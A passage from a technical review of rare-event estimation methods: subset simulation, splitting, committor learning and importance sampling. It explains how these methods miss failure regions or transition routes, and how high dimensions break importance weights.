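Suppose the set below the current threshold has several pieces. Let sᵢ be the fraction of the samples in piece i, and let rᵢ be the fraction of that piece's probability that remains below the next threshold. The estimated factor is then, apart from sampling noise,

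s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …

If all the rᵢ are equal, this sum is the same however the samples are distributed, even if they are all in one piece. The four quadrants are mirror images, so their rᵢ are equal at every threshold. The first population comes from plain Monte Carlo and covers all four quadrants, so their full probability is included at the start. If some quadrants later lose all their samples, the samples in the others still give the right ratio for all four.

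*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) tested this function with b² = 24, using 10,000 runs for each sample size. The true failure probability is about 1.35 × 10⁻⁶. Runs with 500 samples per threshold averaged 1.52 × 10⁻⁶ and runs with 4,000 averaged 1.38 × 10⁻⁶, although typical runs did not reach all four regions. The averages were slightly too high, whereas Breitung expected them to be too low.

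The lost regions still matter to an engineer who wants to know how the system can fail. A run that ends in two of the four quadrants gives a reasonable estimate of the failure probability but finds only half of the failure modes.

### A region that is negligible until the end

Breitung's piecewise linear example has two inputs and two regions that shrink at very different rates. The limit state function is the smaller of g₁ and g₂:

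- g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ beyond it
- g₂ = 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ beyond it

The system fails if u₁ is at least 4 or u₂ is at least 5. Failures on the right (large u₁) have probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and failures at the top (large u₂) have probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The right region therefore holds 99% of the failure probability. But g falls quickly toward the top at first and slowly later, while toward the right it does the reverse. At intermediate thresholds, nearly all of the probability is at the top:

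| Threshold | Probability at the top | Probability on the right | Share on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% |
| 0.1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 60% |
| 0 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 99% |

Between the thresholds 0.3 and 0.2, the top region keeps 6% of its probability and the right region keeps 67%. A run that loses the right region at 0.3 has samples only at the top, so it estimates the conditional probability for this step at about 6%. It makes similar errors at the later thresholds and ends with a failure probability estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too low. With 500 samples per threshold, the formula for the estimate's coefficient of variation gives 34%, ignoring correlation.

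The loss is likely with 500 samples and a fraction of 10%. The second threshold is then about 0.27, where the right region has just under 1% of the probability. On average, only about half a seed out of 50 lies there, so most runs have none. A run with one seed there gives the region 2% of its samples, more than twice the correct share, and the final estimate is too high by about the same factor.

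Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran subset simulation 100 times with these settings, and 77 of the runs never reached the neighbourhood of the design point on the right. The mean of all 100 estimates was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the other 23 must have averaged about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, three times the true value of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Hardly any single run gave an estimate close to the true value.

Breitung, in *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, calls subset simulation "systematically biased". In this example, that criticism fits the run an engineer is likely to get, but not the average over many runs. Kanjilal and Bect ran the method 10,000 times with 500 samples per threshold, and the mean estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, within about 1% of the true value. The typical error of a single run, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of 78.

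Repeating the run helps here, unlike in the two-sided Gaussian tail. If 77% of runs miss the right region, ten runs will all miss it only about 7% of the time. Otherwise, the engineer will see estimates that differ by a factor of several hundred and know that something is wrong.

### When the nearest failure point jumps

Breitung explains the problem in terms of the design point, which for each threshold c is the point nearest the origin where g = c. Subset simulation tends to follow this point as c falls. In the piecewise linear example, the design point moves up the vertical axis until c reaches 0.11. Then it jumps to the horizontal axis, because (4 − c, 0) is now nearer the origin than (0, 5 − 10c), but the samples around the old point continue up the vertical axis.

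The main failure region is harder to find in Breitung's later example. Along the diagonal toward the upper right, g falls from 0.6 at the origin to zero at distance 6. Toward the lower left, it rises to 1.0 at distance 4 and then drops to zero at distance 5. The lower-left region accounts for almost all of the failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. His run went to the upper right, where the second-order formula gives a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

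With 500 samples, only about one run in 600 would have any draw in the lower left that survives the first threshold. Ten runs would almost certainly give similar estimates, all more than 700 times too low, so repeating the run would not reveal the error.

Abrupt changes in g can also come from the transformation to standard normal space. Breitung gives an example in which one input is Gaussian up to 3.5 standard deviations and has a much heavier tail above that. Failures in this tail have a probability of around 2 × 10⁻⁶. But the samples start near the origin, where they give no information about the tail and g falls faster along the other input. They therefore moved toward failures along that other input, which have a total probability below 10⁻⁸.

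The manual for OpenTURNS, a software library for uncertainty analysis, cites Breitung's counterexamples on its *Subset sampling method* page and advises users to draw on any physical insight they have into the system.

Breitung proposes searching for the lowest value of g on a sphere around the origin, then on larger and larger spheres, starting afresh from several points each time. In the piecewise linear example, g is lowest at the top of the circle of radius 3 but on the right of the circle of radius 4. A fresh search on the larger circle could therefore find the failure region on the right even though the previous search ended at the top. He presents this as an outline and acknowledges that it takes more time than subset simulation.

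### Separate thresholds for separate parts of the space

Ordinary subset simulation ranks all the samples together to choose the seeds. In the piecewise linear example, it rejects the samples on the right at the second threshold, although samples generated from them would have ranked higher later. Two modifications rank samples only against others in the same part of the input space.

Branching subset simulation, which Kinnear and DiazDelaO proposed in 2022, uses its samples to determine where to divide the space. It compares each sample with a chosen percentage of its nearest neighbours and marks it as a local best if it has the lowest g among them. If there are several local bests, the method divides the space into cells by assigning each point to the nearest one. It then runs subset simulation separately in each cell and adds up the estimates. Kinnear and DiazDelaO prove that the bias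 of the total disappears as the number of samples grows.

In an example run on the piecewise linear function with a neighbour percentage of 20%, the method found two local bests in the first population, and its branches reached both failure regions. It also made an unnecessary second split, which used extra evaluations but didn't affect the estimate. A lower percentage leads to more splits, and at 100% the method is ordinary subset simulation.

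A split requires a sample that is already closer to failure than its neighbours. In the example with the hidden lower-left region, g starts to fall only beyond distance 4, and a draw from f gets that far in this direction about once in 32,000 attempts, so the branching method would usually not split there.

Kanjilal and Bect divide the space in advance into bins, each covering a range of directions from the origin. At every stage, each bin has its own threshold, set so that about 20% of its samples are kept. The probability of failure in a bin is the bin's known probability times the product of the fractions kept at each stage, and the total is the sum over the bins. If a bin hasn't reached failure yet, the probability of its current set is an upper bound on its contribution, and this bound shrinks with each stage. The run stops when these bounds add up to less than a thousandth of the probability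 already found.

The choice of bins largely determined the result on the piecewise linear function. Each row below summarises 10,000 runs:

| Method | Samples per threshold | Mean estimate | Typical error of one run | Evaluations of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subset simulation | 500 | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 78 | 4,527 |
| Ordinary subset simulation | 4,000 | 3.26 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 5.1 | 29,347 |
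| Two bins, one for each region | 500 | 3.61 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 3.2 | 4,816 |
| Two bins, one for each region | 4,000 | 3.25 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 1.5 | 37,845 |
| Two bins, u₁ < 0 and u₁ > 0 | 500 | 3.51 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 76 | 5,093 |
| Two bins, u₁ < 0 and u₁ > 0 | 4,000 | 3.27 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 5.6 | 39,787 |

With well-chosen bins, 4,816 evaluations gave a smaller typical error than ordinary subset simulation did with 29,347. Dividing at u₁ = 0 brought no improvement, because the right region shared a bin with half of the top region, whose samples crowded out those from the right region as before. Dividing at u₂ = 0 worked almost as well as giving each region its own bin. The lower bin then contained half of the right region and no other failure region, so even a run that missed the other half would be off by only about a factor of two.

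On the function with four equal regions, using a separate bin for each quadrant kept samples in all four regions but made the estimate of the total failure probability slightly worse. With 4,000 samples per threshold, the estimate's coefficient of variation rose from 49% to 59%, because the same number of samples was used to estimate four thresholds instead of one.

Kanjilal and Bect suggest that engineers use what they know about a system's failure modes to choose the bins. Without such knowledge, the obvious choice is one bin for each combination of input signs, but 20 inputs have more than a million combinations. As future work, they propose learning the bins from the samples instead.

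### Searching away from the regions already found

Niching importance sampling, a 2026 method by Kinnear and DiazDelaO, explores the failure region before fitting a proposal. The name comes from evolutionary algorithms, where niching keeps a population spread over several good solutions.

The search starts from one random input and runs a single Markov chain of ten samples. The sample with the lowest g starts the next chain, whose samples may not exceed that value of g, and the search continues this way until a chain reaches failure. The method records one failure point and starts again from a new random input. During later searches, it rejects any sample that seems to belong to the same region as a recorded point. To check this, it calculates g halfway between the two points and treats them as belonging to different regions if the midpoint is safer than both.

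In the piecewise linear example, (4.3, 0) and (0, 5.2) are both failures. Their midpoint, (2.15, 2.6), is safe, with g = 0.24, so the method assigns the two points to separate regions. The test gives the wrong answer if the midpoint of two points in separate regions is also a failure, for instance because it lies in a third region. The method then treats the two regions as one and avoids the second for the rest of the search.

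When the test keeps rejecting the random starting points, the method adds more and more noise to them, up to a standard deviation of 4. This should let it find the hidden lower-left region in Breitung's later example, because some of the starting points will land beyond the distance at which g begins to fall.

The method then runs longer chains from each recorded failure. A chain that stays in one region can't show how probable that region is relative to the others, so the number of samples in each region is weak evidence of its share of P. The method fits a mixture with one component per recorded point and uses importance weights to correct the components' proportions. It then estimates P by ordinary importance sampling with this mixture.

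Kinnear and DiazDelaO compared it with the improved cross-entropy method and with sequential importance sampling, a version of subset simulation that uses the improved method's smooth threshold. The piecewise linear function is the one on which its estimates formed two separate peaks. The table shows the mean of 100 runs, with the coefficient of variation in brackets:

| Problem | Reference | Sequential importance sampling | Improved cross-entropy | Niching |
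|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear function | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ (280%) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ (35%) | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ (7%) |
| Function with a safe ridge before the main region | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ (522%) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ (14%) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ (8%) |
| Two masses on springs | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ (262%) | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ (42%) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ (8%) |
| Vehicle suspension | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ (25%) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ (4%) |

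Niching needed between 1,440 and 2,620 evaluations per run, while the other methods needed at least 10,000. The spring system has random stiffnesses and fails if one of the masses moves too far within 20 seconds. Its failure region has two disconnected pieces, one about three times as probable as the other. On the vehicle suspension, sequential importance sampling produced no failures in any of its 100 runs.

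The niching estimates are also slightly biased. On the piecewise linear function, their mean was 3.05 × 10⁻⁵, about 5% below the exact value. The standard error of that mean is 0.7%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The stopping rule may be part of the reason. It ends a run when the coefficient of variation calculated from the run's own draws falls below 10%, so it tends to stop runs whose estimates are still too low.

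Kinnear and DiazDelaO also rewrote the same problems with 100 and 300 inputs, keeping the failure probabilities unchanged. The niching method's mean estimates stayed within about 11% of the reference values, using up to 52,500 evaluations per run. On the spring system with 100 inputs, the improved cross-entropy method gave a mean estimate of 7.9 × 10⁻⁶, less than a third of the reference value, with a coefficient of variation of only 6%.

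The search stops once it has recorded slightly more than a set number of failure points, which was ten in these tests. Kinnear and DiazDelaO warn that if the number of important regions exceeds this limit, the estimate will almost certainly be too low. The method calculates an effective number of regions from the fitted mixture, and they advise raising the limit and rerunning the search if that number comes close to it. If there are very many regions, plain Monte Carlo may take less computation than modelling each one.

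## Multilevel splitting when a transition has two routes

Some rare failures are sudden transitions. For example, a molecule may keep one shape for billions of simulation steps and then change to another almost at once. Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of such a transition by simulating many paths and copying those that come nearest to completing it, much as subset simulation copies the inputs nearest to failure. If the transition can follow two routes, nearly every run may end up copying paths along only one of them.

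### Copying the most advanced paths

Let A be the set of states around the starting point and B the failure set. The process starts just outside A, and p is the probability that it reaches B before returning to A. A level function gives each state a number that is higher nearer to B. As in subset simulation, p is then a product of larger probabilities, one for each step up a series of levels. *Large deviations for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* cites 1951 work by Kahn and Harris for this product.

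Choosing good levels in advance requires knowledge of the system that engineers often lack, as Cérou and Guyader (2007) point out in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*. Their adaptive method lets the simulated paths set the levels. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, give a version for processes that move in discrete time steps:

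1. Simulate N paths from the starting point until each returns to A or reaches B.
2. Score each path by the highest level it reached.
3. Discard the path with the lowest score, Z.
4. Pick a surviving path at random and copy it up to the first moment it exceeds Z. From there, continue the copy with new random noise until it returns to A or reaches B.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every path has passed a final level at the edge of B.
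6. Multiply together the fractions that survived each round, then multiply by the fraction of the final paths that reached B.

With 100 paths, each round multiplies the estimate by 0.99, so a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹¹ takes about 2,340 rounds.

A copied path that never gets higher than the point where it branched off may have exactly the same score as its parent. When paths tie for the lowest score, the algorithm must discard all of them and reduce the surviving fraction accordingly. In a one-dimensional test with a true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, a version that always discarded exactly one path gave an average estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻¹², about 86 times too low. If all N paths tie, the run ends with an estimate of zero.

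Bréhier and colleagues prove that the correct version is unbiased for any number of paths and any level function, provided all of B lies above the final level. Earlier proofs covered only an idealised algorithm. The choice of level function therefore affects only how much the estimates vary, though that variation can be very large.

### The committor

The ideal level function is the committor, the probability q(x) that a process now in state x reaches B before A. It is 0 in A and 1 in B.

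To reach B, a path must first pass the committor level z, and from any point on that level it succeeds with probability z. So p equals z times the probability of reaching the level. Because the chance of success is the same everywhere on the level, it doesn't matter which survivors the algorithm copies.

The size of the error follows from the number of rounds. Each round lowers the logarithm of the estimate by about 1/N. With the committor as level function, the number of rounds follows a Poisson distribution with mean −N log(p), and its standard deviation is the square root of that mean. Dividing by N gives the relative error of the estimate:

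√(−log(p)/N)

Lecture slides by Bréhier give the same result. For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, the error is 12%. Such a run needs about 14,000 copied paths, while plain Monte Carlo would need 72 million full paths for the same accuracy.

In practice nobody knows the committor, since its value at the starting point is the probability p that the simulation is meant to estimate. Engineers instead use a rough substitute, such as the distance travelled from A.

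### A particle with two ways across

Bréhier and colleagues tested three such substitutes on a particle moving in a plane. At each time step, the particle moves a little downhill on an energy surface and receives a random push, which is weaker at lower temperatures. The surface has two deep wells, A near (−1, 0) and B near (1, 0), with a hill between them. The particle can pass the hill on either side:

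- The upper route climbs to a pass near (−0.6, 1.1), crosses a shallow basin near (0, 1.5) and leaves it over a matching pass on the right.
- The lower route crosses a single pass below the hill, at x = 0.

Based on the formula for the surface, the passes on the upper route are about 2.35 units of energy above the wells, and the pass on the lower route is about 2.6 units above them. The upper route's share of the transitions therefore grows as the temperature falls.

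The three level functions were the distance from the centre of A, the closeness to the centre of B, and the x coordinate. All three seem reasonable, since B lies directly to the right of A. Bréhier and colleagues did two to six million runs at each temperature, with 100 paths in each run.

The failure probability in the table below comes from runs that used the distance from A, which gave by far the most stable results. The last two columns are for runs that used the x coordinate. They give the average estimate from runs whose successful paths all took the same route, along with the share of such runs among the runs that reached B.

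| Temperature | Failure probability | Share of upper route | x coordinate: lower route only | x coordinate: upper route only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.115 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 70% | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ (98% of runs) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ (0.08%) |
| 0.107 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 72% | 9.7 × 10⁻¹¹ (98%) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ (0.05%) |
| 0.100 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 74% | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ (99%) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ (0.04%) |

At the lowest temperature, runs that found only the lower route gave an average estimate 71% below the true value. That estimate is close to the probability of the lower route alone, about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹. Runs that found only the upper route gave estimates about 2,000 times too high.

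### Why the x coordinate loses the upper route

The difference comes from the energy surface. At x = −0.6, a particle has climbed about 1.1 units if it moved right along the bottom of the well, but 2.35 units if it is on the upper pass. At a temperature of 0.1, the position on the pass is several hundred thousand times less likely, so a population of 100 paths at that level will almost certainly have none there.

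The x coordinate gives the same level to the particle on the upper pass and the particle at the bottom, although their committors are very different. The particle on the upper pass has about an even chance of falling into the shallow basin, and from there an even chance of leaving towards B, so its committor is around ¼. The particle at the bottom still has most of its climb ahead, and its committor is well below 1 in 100,000. The lower route climbs as high as the upper pass only at about x = −0.2, and by then all the surviving paths are usually on the lower route.

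Closeness to B has the same defect. A particle on the upper pass is slightly farther from B than it was at the start, so its climb does not count as progress. Distance from A, however, puts the first passes on the two routes at similar levels, about 1.2 and 1.05.

Even with the distance from A as the level function, only 1% of the successful runs at the lowest temperature used both routes. About half used only the upper route, with an average estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and about half used only the lower, with an average of 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹. These averages are 2.4 and 0.8 times the true value, so losing a route matters much less than with the x coordinate. Of all runs, 38% returned zero, often because paths got stuck in the shallow basin and tied at the same level. Only 8% of runs with the x coordinate returned zero, but the distance from A was still the better level function.

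### Apparent bias

The estimates with the x coordinate are unbiased, although almost every run gives a value that is too low. Researchers call this apparent bias. A simplified version with a single halfway level shows how it arises:

| Route | Probability of reaching halfway | Probability of B from there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Upper | 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

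The true probability is 4 × 10⁻⁷. Only one in 10,000 of the paths that get halfway is on the upper route, so a population of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing one. Suppose each run measures everything else exactly. In 99 runs out of 100, all the halfway paths are on the lower route and the estimate is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷, which is 75% too low. In the remaining run, the upper route makes up 1% of the population instead of 0.01%, and the estimate is about 10⁻² × 0.01 × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 75 times too high. The average over the runs is 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 4 × 10⁻⁷, as the theorem requires. But an engineer who makes ten runs has a 90% chance of getting only estimates near 10⁻⁷.

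The real experiment, run at a temperature of 0.1, was more extreme. Bréhier and colleagues averaged the estimates from six million runs that used the x coordinate and got 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The 100 largest estimates accounted for about three quarters of that average, and the rest averaged only 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. An engineer would need around 40,000 runs to have an even chance of seeing at least one estimate as large as those 100.

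The reported confidence intervals imply that the estimate from a single run has a standard deviation of about 700 times the true probability with the x coordinate and about 35 times with the distance from A. For the committor, the ideal formula gives 0.48 times, so even the best of the three substitutes was far from ideal.

A second experiment confirms that the problem comes from having two routes, not from the small probability. It has two coordinates, x and y, that must each cross from −1 to 1, and an energy term that pulls them together like a spring. With a strong spring, the coordinates cross together, so there is only one route, and all the level functions, including x alone, gave similar scatter. With a weak spring, either coordinate can cross first, which makes two equally likely routes. The failure probability stayed about the same, but x alone now gave much more scatter than the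 other level functions, all of which treat the two coordinates alike.

### Conditions for efficient splitting

*A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1998) derives necessary conditions for splitting to be asymptotically efficient. The levels have to be consistent with the most likely path to the failure set. Levels defined by the x coordinate violate this condition at low temperatures, because the most likely path to x = −0.6 runs along the bottom of the well, while the most likely path to B goes over the upper pass. The paper also shows that splitting will often fail to be efficient even with appropriate levels, so the condition isn't sufficient.

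*On efficiency of multilevel splitting* presents an asymptotically efficient scheme that needs only a large-deviations analysis of the process. For a complicated molecule, that analysis may be as hard to obtain as the committor.

According to Bréhier and colleagues, among the paths that reach a given level, the proportion on each route should change little from one level to the next. In the simplified example, the upper route's share rises from 0.01% at the halfway point to 75% at the end.

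They recommend running the algorithm with several level functions and adding runs until the confidence intervals overlap. Since every level function gives an unbiased estimate, a lasting disagreement means some estimates haven't converged. At a temperature of 0.077, the intervals for the three functions still didn't overlap after six million runs.

Agreement is less informative, because two level functions may favour the same route. At a temperature of 0.1, leaving out the 100 largest of the six million estimates gives an average of 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ for closeness to B and 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for the x coordinate. Someone who compared only these two level functions in a few hundred runs could easily accept an estimate about a quarter of the true probability. The comparison works only if runs with at least one level function have a reasonable chance of sampling the other route.

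### Learning the committor from simulations

Since no simple level function is reliable, researchers now train neural networks to approximate the committor. Outside A and B, the committor at any point equals its average value a short time later, so a network can learn from short pieces of simulated path, most of which never reach B.

Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026), in *Approximating committor functions*, combine such training with adaptive splitting. They begin with short paths near A and B and fit a crude committor. Splitting with this committor produces paths that get further. They add these paths to the training data and fit again, repeating the process until the committor hardly changes.

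Their test surface has a Z-shaped route, so the particle has to travel back towards its starting side partway through. The procedure converged after four iterations. They then compared three level functions, using ten runs of 100 paths for each:

| Level function | Estimated probability of going from A to B |
|---|---|
| Progress along the straight line from A to B | (0.3 ± 0.7) × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learned committor | (4.4 ± 1.1) × 10⁻⁷ |
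| Committor from a numerical solution on a grid | (5.6 ± 1.0) × 10⁻⁷ |

The straight-line estimate was about one-sixteenth of the value from the grid solution, and its confidence interval excluded the correct value. Pigeon and colleagues identify this as apparent bias. The learned committor removed nearly all of the error without prior knowledge of the route.

A learned committor doesn't have to be exact to be used in splitting. If the network is trained first and then kept fixed during the run, the unbiasedness theorem applies to it as it does to any other level function. *Ceci n'est pas un committor, yet it samples like one* (2026) describes a training rule that needs less computation and still gives reliable sampling without aiming for the exact committor, though it is for a different sampling method.

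However, *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* (2026) reports that the committor is harder to learn accurately away from the transition state, where a process is about equally likely to complete the transition or return to its starting state. In the two-route problem, splitting loses the upper route early in the climb, where the committor is tiny and hardest to learn.

### Whether one route can reveal the other

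Suppose every training path on the two-route surface took the lower route. The committor equation also holds on the upper pass, but training uses it only at sampled points, so the network has to extrapolate there. Its output may well depend mostly on x. If so, it will give the upper pass a value below 1 in 100,000, when the true value is about ¼. Splitting would then discard paths that start to climb there, as it does when x itself is the coordinate.

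The convergence test that Pigeon and colleagues use wouldn't reveal this, because it compares successive committors at points taken from successful paths, which would all be on the lower route. They stress that the training data must cover all the relevant parts of the space. Their Z-shaped surface doesn't test whether the procedure can discover a separate route, because all transitions on it follow the same overall course.

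*Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning* (Negedly, Falkner and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem with transition path sampling, the standard method in the paper's field. That method starts from one successful path, picks a point on it and simulates forwards and backwards from there to make another. Successive paths resemble each other, so the method can stay on one route for a long time. Negedly and colleagues instead train a second network to generate independent starting points where the learned committor is about ½. On a surface with two routes, their method reached the correct proportion of paths on each route far sooner than the standard method.

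But the initial training set already included 100 points from successful paths. Negedly and colleagues warn that new points are "unlikely to land in yet unexplored modes", meaning regions the initial set did not cover. They add a fine-tuning stage that gives more weight to regions the network generates too rarely, but this can't help with regions the network never generates.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) obtained the most encouraging result in *Following the Committor Flow*, using the same energy surface as Bréhier and colleagues. They first ran a simulation that pushed the particle back and forth along the straight line between the wells, and trained a committor on it. From points where the committor was about ½, they followed its slope down to A and up to B, and grouped the resulting curves into routes. They then ran new simulations along each route and trained the committor again.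 This procedure found both the upper and the lower route.

The initial data probably included both routes around the hill. Although the straight line follows neither, the first simulation left the particle free to move sideways, and only the later ones confined it to a narrow band around each route. The committor separated these routes, which is useful but easier than inferring a route that no simulation has visited.

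Chen and colleagues also applied the method to small molecules. For alanine dipeptide, a standard test case, they found all the known relevant routes, and they report that similar committor-based methods had found only one. For the larger trialanine, they found 21 routes. They missed the slowest of the five routes that an earlier study had found, and nothing in their own results indicated that a route was missing.

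Chen and colleagues found the routes, but in all four of their test systems the estimated transition rate was between 2 and 4.5 times lower than the reference value. On the two-route surface, the reference rate was more than four times the estimate, although the stated 99% interval extended less than 1% either side of the estimate. They consider their rates consistent with those from other methods and don't attribute the differences to missed routes.

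*All Paths All at Once* (2026) searches for routes before it starts learning the committor. Several linked simulations explore the space between the two end states using only the energy, and further calculations then pick out the candidate routes. On the surface with two wells, such a search could find the shallow basin at the top because its energy is low, even if no simulated path had yet crossed it on the way to B.

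## Failure regions in hundreds of dimensions

Many of the test problems so far had only two inputs, so a plot could show every failure region. A model of a building in an earthquake may have a thousand inputs. Extra inputs need not make failure rarer or add failure regions, but they change where typical failures lie. As a result, the importance weights can become very unreliable even when the proposal is aimed at the right region, and a random search almost never finds a second region.

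### Samples lie in a thin shell

In standard normal space, the squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of the squares of its n inputs, and each square averages 1. The distance is therefore close to √n, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 for any large n. With 1,000 inputs, 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, but the volume near it is so small that samples practically never land there.

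Suppose the system fails when u₁ ≥ 4, so the failure probability P is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the design point is at distance 4 from the origin. A typical failure has u₁ around 4.2, and its other 999 inputs look like those of any safe sample. It is 31.9 from the origin and 31.6 from the design point, and the directions from the origin to the two points differ by 82°. The density is about 10²¹⁷ times higher at the design point than at a typical failure, but hardly any failures occur near the design point.

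In *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008) used this geometry to explain how several well-known methods perform. They called the shell the Important Ring, according to *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022). They also showed that choosing a good importance sampling density is practically impossible for strongly nonlinear problems.

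Curvature that is barely noticeable at the design point can matter a great deal in the shell. Suppose the system fails when

u₁ ≥ 5 − 0.001(u₂² + … + u₁₀₀₀²)

The design point is at distance 5, so the first-order method gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. But the sum in brackets is nearly always close to 999, so for nearly all samples the boundary is near u₁ = 4. The failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 110 times the first-order estimate. The second-order formula, which includes all 999 curvatures, gives 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* concludes that the first-order method may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems but gives no indication of its own accuracy.

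### How the weights collapse

Au and Beck (2003), in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, found that proposals based on design points can be suitable for importance sampling with many Gaussian inputs. In the example with u₁ ≥ 4, a Gaussian centred at the design point with variance 1 in every direction works as well with 1,000 inputs as with one. The 999 irrelevant inputs have the same density under f and under the proposal, so they cancel out of the weight, and 10,000 draws give an error of 2.1%. The same kind of proposal gives an error below 3% for the curved boundary.

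This depends on getting the spread right. If the proposal has standard deviation s in an irrelevant direction, that direction multiplies the mean square of the weights by

s²/√(2s² − 1)

For s = 1.1, the factor is only 1.0154 per input, but the factors for separate inputs multiply, giving about 4.6 for 100 inputs and 4.4 million for 1,000. With 10,000 draws, the coefficient of variation rises from 2.1% to 4.9% for 100 inputs and to about 4,900% for 1,000. The factor is even larger when the proposal is too narrow. For s = 0.9, it is about 2 trillion for 1,000 inputs, and for s below 0.71 it is infinite. Beh and colleagues give the general formula for Gaussian proposals.

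This happens because the draws mostly miss the shell. With s = 1.2 and 1,000 inputs, they lie around 38 from the origin, while real failures lie around 32. About one draw in 100 trillion has its irrelevant inputs at the usual distance of 31.6, and its weight is some 7 trillion times what it would be with s = 1. Nine in ten runs of 10,000 draws include no failure within 34 of the origin, and their estimates average less than a ten-thousandth of P. The estimator is still unbiased, but its expected value comes from runs too rare to see in practice. With s = 1.1 the effect is milder, and the half of runs that draw no failure close enough to the shell average about 30% of P.

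Unlike a missed region, this error shows up in the effective sample size, because a handful of failures carry most of the total weight.

### Failures that need many inputs to be high

An estimate can be inefficient even with a single failure region and a correct covariance. In *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023) analysed failures that require all n inputs to exceed a threshold t. Exponential tilting centres the proposal on the design point, where every input equals t. Each input of a draw then exceeds t with probability ½, so on average only one draw in 2ⁿ is a failure.

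They show that the mean square of a weighted draw, divided by P², is

[exp(t²) Φ(−2t) / Φ(−t)²]ⁿ

For large t this is roughly (1.25t)ⁿ. The tilt is still asymptotically efficient for any fixed n, because a power of t grows more slowly than 1/P. For a fixed failure probability of about 10⁻⁶, however, the formula gives very different costs:

| Inputs that must all exceed t | Threshold t | Distance of design point | Draws for a 10% error |
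|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 540 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 3.4 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.1 | 310,000 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 million |

In the last row, failure requires 20 inputs to be above their medians at once. No single input has to be unusual, so the design point is at the origin. The tilt therefore leaves the sampling distribution unchanged, and the method needs as many samples as plain Monte Carlo. This result is purely theoretical and concerns one region of a particular shape. A system with several such regions would have the same difficulty in each.

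### Random search directions

Directional sampling, which calculates the failure probability along random directions, did badly in the comparison with ALOE. With two inputs and failure at u₁ ≥ 4, every direction in the right half of the plane meets the failure boundary and contributes to the estimate. With 1,000 inputs, nearly all samples are about 31.6 from the origin, so a direction contributes much only if it meets the boundary within about that distance, which roughly one in 30,000 does. Directional sampling is then no better than plain Monte Carlo, and it takes several evaluations of g to find where failure begins along each direction.

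Someone looking for a second design point might also hope that a random direction will point roughly towards it. The share of directions within a fixed angle of a given one shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs. For an angle of 60°, it falls roughly like 0.87ⁿ:

| Inputs | Directions within 60° of a given one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶⁴ |

With 100 inputs, a failure region that lies entirely within 60° of one direction has a probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸. A region probable enough to matter must therefore cover much wider angles, as the half-space does, but a random direction still reaches it about as rarely as a plain Monte Carlo sample does. A search needs other information, such as the gradient of g, or a change to the problem that makes failures common.

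### Magnifying the inputs

The method in *Rare event estimation with sequential directional importance sampling (SDIS)* (Cheng, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) starts by magnifying every input, usually by a factor of 3. In one test, the failure regions are two half-spaces at distance 4 on opposite sides of the origin, with a total probability of 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. Magnification raises this to 18%, however many inputs there are. The method draws magnified samples until it has 100 failures, which takes about 550 draws, and about half of the failures will be on each side.

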